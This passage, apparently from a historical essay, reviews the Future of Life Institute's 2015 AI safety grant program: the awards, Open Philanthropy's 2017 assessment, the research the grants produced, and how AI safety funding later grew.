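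The claim about the book started a longer argument. One person called it false and credited Bostrom and several colleagues with much of the thinking. This person thought it was fair for Bostrom to get six times as much as MIRI, given what FHI and MIRI had produced. The same person expected MIRI to benefit from FLI's $111,757 grant to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, because some of the center's alumni might become MIRI researchers.

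Someone else granted that Bostrom had seen the importance of the problem first, but thought Yudkowsky had done more work on it and published earlier. The evidence that Bostrom saw it first was an online exchange from 1998, when Yudkowsky was 19. Yudkowsky argued that if there was an objectively right thing to do, people could rely on superintelligent machines to do it. Bostrom replied, "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". Yudkowsky came to a similar view some years later.

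The size of the awards probably had little to do with who thought of what in 1998. Bostrom had won a center grant and MIRI a project grant, which tied for fourth largest of the 32 project grants. MIRI was pleased. Its *Grants and fundraisers* gives its total as $299,310, including $49,310 for the forecasting project AI Impacts, and adds that its researchers would collaborate on Evans's and Ramana Kumar's projects. But the other $250,000 was spread over three years, which is about $83,000 a year, or 7% of what MIRI had received in contributions in 2014. MIRI still depended on its donors, and announced its summer fundraiser in the same post.

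### The rest of the $10 million

FLI recommended the winners to a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which sent the money to their institutions. Because of how Musk's money arrived, a three-year grant was formally a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for some grantees to plan hires and get their universities to approve them.

In July 2015, FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas proved most promising. It did not open the second round until December 2017, when it issued the call for its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*.

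This round was narrower and concentrated on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can apply what it knows across many fields as people do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million, and FLI awarded $2 million to ten of them. The two largest grants were $276,000 each. Allan Dafoe of Yale received one for a program on the governance of AI, and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University received the other for a formal study of how to control "universal AI", an ideal of intelligence that no real computer could run. Two of the 2015 winners, Evans and Stefano Ermon of Stanford, won again.

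Without Open Philanthropy's share, the awards from the two rounds come to about $7.5 million. Some of the other $2.5 million presumably paid for reviewing, meetings and outreach, which the pledge was also meant to cover. Open Philanthropy also helped with such costs, later granting FLI $100,000, mainly to run a call for proposals on technical research. FLI's *Finances* credits Musk with funding the first program but does not account for the remainder. Musk may also not have paid the full pledge. According to the blog Socialism Or Your Money Back (2019), Tegmark had received $9 million from him for FLI's research.

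## How was the grant program judged afterwards?

Open Philanthropy, the second funder of the 2015 grants, published the most detailed assessment of them in April 2017, about a year and a half into the projects. It had given $1,186,000, mainly to help the field of AI safety grow, and it warned that this aim made success hard to assess.

### Open Philanthropy's update

Open Philanthropy's update was a quick review by people who had taken part in the program. Many of its judgements came from Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and had since become Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, and from Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's main contact with FLI at the time. They did not evaluate the projects in depth, and Open Philanthropy had low confidence in its ratings. FLI's staff read the update before publication. To keep rough impressions from hurting anyone's reputation,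 Open Philanthropy left out most of the projects' names, so outsiders cannot compare the ratings with the work.

The table shows how Open Philanthropy sorted the projects. One group is grants to people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and overlapped heavily with the early AI safety field.

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's view | Would the work have happened anyway? |
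|---|---|---|
| 4 | particularly likely to help the field grow | no view given |
| 9 | promising enough that it might have funded them itself | unlikely |
| 6 on policy and strategy | it would probably not have funded them | somewhat likely for at least some |
| 8 within effective altruism | minor benefits from being grouped with the other projects | somewhat likely, in a similar form |
| 2, to the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer program SPARC | likely to be valuable | no view given |

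The groups add up to 29, and the update has no rating for the other eight projects. Open Philanthropy, a funder with some interest in finding successes, judged 13 of the 37 projects, about a third, to be clear successes or close to it. For another 14, it thought at least some of the work would have gone ahead without FLI.

The result could look worse if the projects were weighted by grant size. The six policy projects are not named, so it is unclear whether they included the Oxford–Cambridge center, which received more than a fifth of all the money.

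Open Philanthropy looked separately at the roughly eight marginal projects, which had been below the cut-off before it decided to contribute. Judging by the grantees' first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That is encouraging, since these projects are the best guide to what a little more money would have bought. But the grantees were reporting on their own work, and the projects could run for up to three years. A stronger test would have followed the applicants who narrowly missed out, to see how many did the research anyway.

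The projects were also cheaper than Open Philanthropy had expected. Many ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which it thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. FLI had encouraged this by telling finalists to ask for less. A professor with that budget would probably have to combine it with other money, and the easiest way is to attach the new grant to a project already under way.

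Open Philanthropy's main worry, about which it had become somewhat more concerned, was that proposals would "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while the researchers carried on with work they would have done anyway. This differs from the LessWrong commenters' worry that skilled grantwriters would beat better researchers, since excellent researchers can also relabel their existing work. FLI had tried to guard against relabelling by calling for research that would "otherwise go unperformed". Open Philanthropy did not say how many of the 37 grants it suspected.

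Lempel thought the benefits of taking part, including Dario Amodei's seat on the review panel, were worth the money, but he was less sure they were worth the substantial time he had spent.

### What the grantees produced

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and to 87 workshops that grantees organised or took part in. Both figures are generous. FLI's page about the program lists 43 publications, but eight of them name no journal, conference or workshop. Four of those eight are by MIRI researchers, and another is a technical report from 2013, the year before FLI was founded.

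The list of talks and events has the same problem. It includes a TEDx talk that Francesca Rossi gave in April 2015, before FLI had chosen the winners. Stuart Russell alone accounts for 19 talks and panels, at venues including CERN and Davos. Open Philanthropy used the totals only to give a rough idea of how many researchers had come across AI safety, and the totals can't show much more than that.

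The papers are better evidence, and some of them did what the researchers had promised. Russell had proposed a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of inferring a person's goals from behaviour. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published it as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In earlier versions of the technique, a machine watched a person who acted as if nobody were watching. In the new one, the person and the robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the robot does best by finding out what the person wants. The paper also proves that the person should sometimes perform the task less efficiently, because doing so can teach the robot more.

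Percy Liang's group at Stanford had proposed ways for a system to detect its own failures. Researchers normally measure a model's error rate by comparing its answers with the correct ones. But once the model is in use, nobody may know the correct answers, and conditions may have changed since training. Jacob Steinhardt and Liang showed in a 2016 paper that researchers can still estimate the error rate from the pattern of agreement among three parts of the input, if those parts are independent of one another once the correct answer is fixed. This is a strong assumption, but the paper addresses exactly the problem described in the proposal.

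Owain Evans, who wanted machines to allow for human failings, also did the work he had proposed. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* describes a program that allows for the possibility that a person has false beliefs, or gives in to temptations as they get closer. If someone sets out for a salad and comes back with a doughnut, the program need not infer that they wanted a doughnut all along. The paper came out in 2015, within four months of the grants' official start, so Evans had almost certainly begun the work before FLI's money arrived. The paper was squarely about AI safety and might well have existed without the grant, which shows that whether work was relevant is a separate question from whether it was existing work relabelled.

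Other entries on FLI's list are harder to classify. Russell and Aijun Bai wrote about a standard planning algorithm, and Stefano Ermon's group at Stanford contributed four papers on hashing, sampling and counting. Ermon had reasonably argued that autonomous systems need probability calculations with guaranteed accuracy. But any AI conference would have accepted these papers in 2014, and the same people could plausibly have written them with a National Science Foundation grant.

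Several grantees had long careers in the field. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT and Steinhardt at Berkeley, and Evans founded a research group called Truthful AI. Paul Christiano, whose grant was for studying how an AI could act as its human overseer would have wanted, worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*.

However, most of these people were already interested in AI safety before 2015. Evans was at FHI, and Christiano had been writing about the subject for years. A grant can keep such people in the field or let them work in it full-time, but their careers are weak evidence that the program drew in newcomers.

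### Effects beyond the projects

Open Philanthropy also looked for wider effects, and its best example was a one-day workshop on reliable machine learning at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. Steinhardt, Liang and the former AAAI president Tom Dietterich organised it with two MIRI researchers and a colleague from Cambridge. One organiser reported to FLI that a research community was "coalescing nicely around these questions". Open Philanthropy agreed that the workshop had helped build the field, though Steinhardt was by then one of its technical advisers.

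MIRI used some of its funding in a similar way. It worked with FHI to hold a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley. Over 50 people from 25 institutions attended, including Russell, Dietterich and Rossi. Bas Steunebrink, whose proposal had said that MIRI's kind of proof achieved little, came to two of the workshops.

The evidence for effects on government funding is weaker. The National Science Foundation (NSF) issued a call for research on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves, and Russell had urged the NSF to include wording similar to FLI's. Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF program director had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, but it did not know whether the grants had contributed. The letter came out before Musk's pledge, so the NSF might have issued the same call if he had given nothing. Even so, Open Philanthropy concluded that professors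 like Russell may have more influence over government research agendas than it had thought.

It also suggested, without specific information to support this, that DARPA's program on explainable AI, which funded systems that can give reasons for their decisions, might be connected with the press and interest around FLI's competition. Finally, it reported an impression that journalists were describing worries about AI more accurately and sympathetically, but treated both the size of the change and any contribution from the grants as unknown.

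### Other verdicts

FLI gave its own verdict when the grants had been running for only four months and there was hardly any research to judge. In *2015*, FLI's review of the year, Conn (2015) welcomed a Washington Post article which argued that this was the year "the beneficial AI movement went mainstream". FLI's *Our history* now describes the competition as the world's first peer-reviewed grant program of its kind, which would be true whether or not the 37 projects succeeded.

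Grantees had reason to praise the program, but their accounts show what the smaller awards could pay for. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI would together pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website. The project was so small that whether anyone worked on it the following year depended on the grant.

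Later writers have mostly praised the conference and said less about the grants. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls the Puerto Rico meeting "a landmark event". According to the *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director in 2015, later described it as a turning point in how seriously academics took the risks. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists the conference and the open letter among its highlights for 2015 but leaves out the grants.

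Some people no longer associate the start of AI safety funding with Musk. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a recent retrospective on LessWrong, calls Open Philanthropy "the donor that started it all". In fact, Musk pledged his gift months before Open Philanthropy first contributed to FLI, and Jaan Tallinn had already been funding the field for years. The mistake is understandable, because Open Philanthropy went on to give much more.

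Open Philanthropy also kept supporting FLI. Its *Future of Life Institute general support* explains that it gave $100,000 in 2016 because the conference had impressed its staff and the competition had attracted "an unexpectedly high number of strong proposals". Open Philanthropy was less confident about FLI's plans for a news service and a campaign against nuclear weapons. It gave another $100,000 in 2017, and Good Ventures records a later grant of $250,000 over two years. These grants suggest that Open Philanthropy thought well of FLI, but they were small compared with the $30 million it gave OpenAI and the $3.75 million it gave MIRI in 2017 alone.

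### How much of the field's growth came from the grants?

AI Impacts put the field's spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. By a rough estimate, FLI's grantees spent about $2.5 million of their grants in 2016, which was three quarters of the field's growth that year. The estimate assumes that they spent nothing in 2015, because money takes months to get through a university's bureaucracy, and 37% of their grants in 2016. The growth in 2015 came mostly from MIRI and from the first researchers in industry.

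The grants mattered most in universities. MIRI was still the largest technical group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. Academic work was much more varied, and most of its funding came through FLI. AI Impacts warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when the grants would run out. FLI's smaller second round replaced only part of the money.

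Funding for AI safety has since grown much larger. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists donations by the main funders that add up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These are best guesses and count some money twice, because some funders give through others. Even if the true figure for 2025 were half as large, the 37 awards of 2015 would equal only about 2% of it.

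The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and the organisation expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, an average of more than Musk's entire $10 million pledge each day. One recent grant, also for $10 million, was to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation, whereas FLI's applicants had waited from January to July. Its main constraint is staff time, which Lempel had doubted was worth spending in 2015.

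The 2015 grants can't be credited with much of this growth, because too many other things happened at about the same time. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014. Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015, three months after the grants began. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016 and gave $5.5 million that year to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. That was 16 times Russell's award from FLI, although *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reports that FLI also helped fund the center.

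Publication counts do not separate these causes either. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) reports a significant increase in research on the subject since 2015. But most papers funded by the grants could not have appeared before 2016, and all kinds of AI research were growing quickly.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out practical research problems for machine learning researchers, had six authors, three of whom had been involved in the grant program. Amodei had sat on FLI's review panel, Christiano had a grant, and Steinhardt worked on Liang's project. The competition may have brought them closer together, or all three may have taken part because they already cared about the subject.

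It is also hard to tell how much Musk's pledge changed Open Philanthropy's own program. Its staff were studying AI risk before they heard about the Puerto Rico conference, so it might have become a major funder without the pledge. But the competition gave it an early chance to read hundreds of proposals and work with Dewey, whom it later hired. In 2017 it thought the grant might also have helped Lempel's working relationship with Dewey and increased Amodei's involvement in AI safety, but it was less confident about these effects than about the others.
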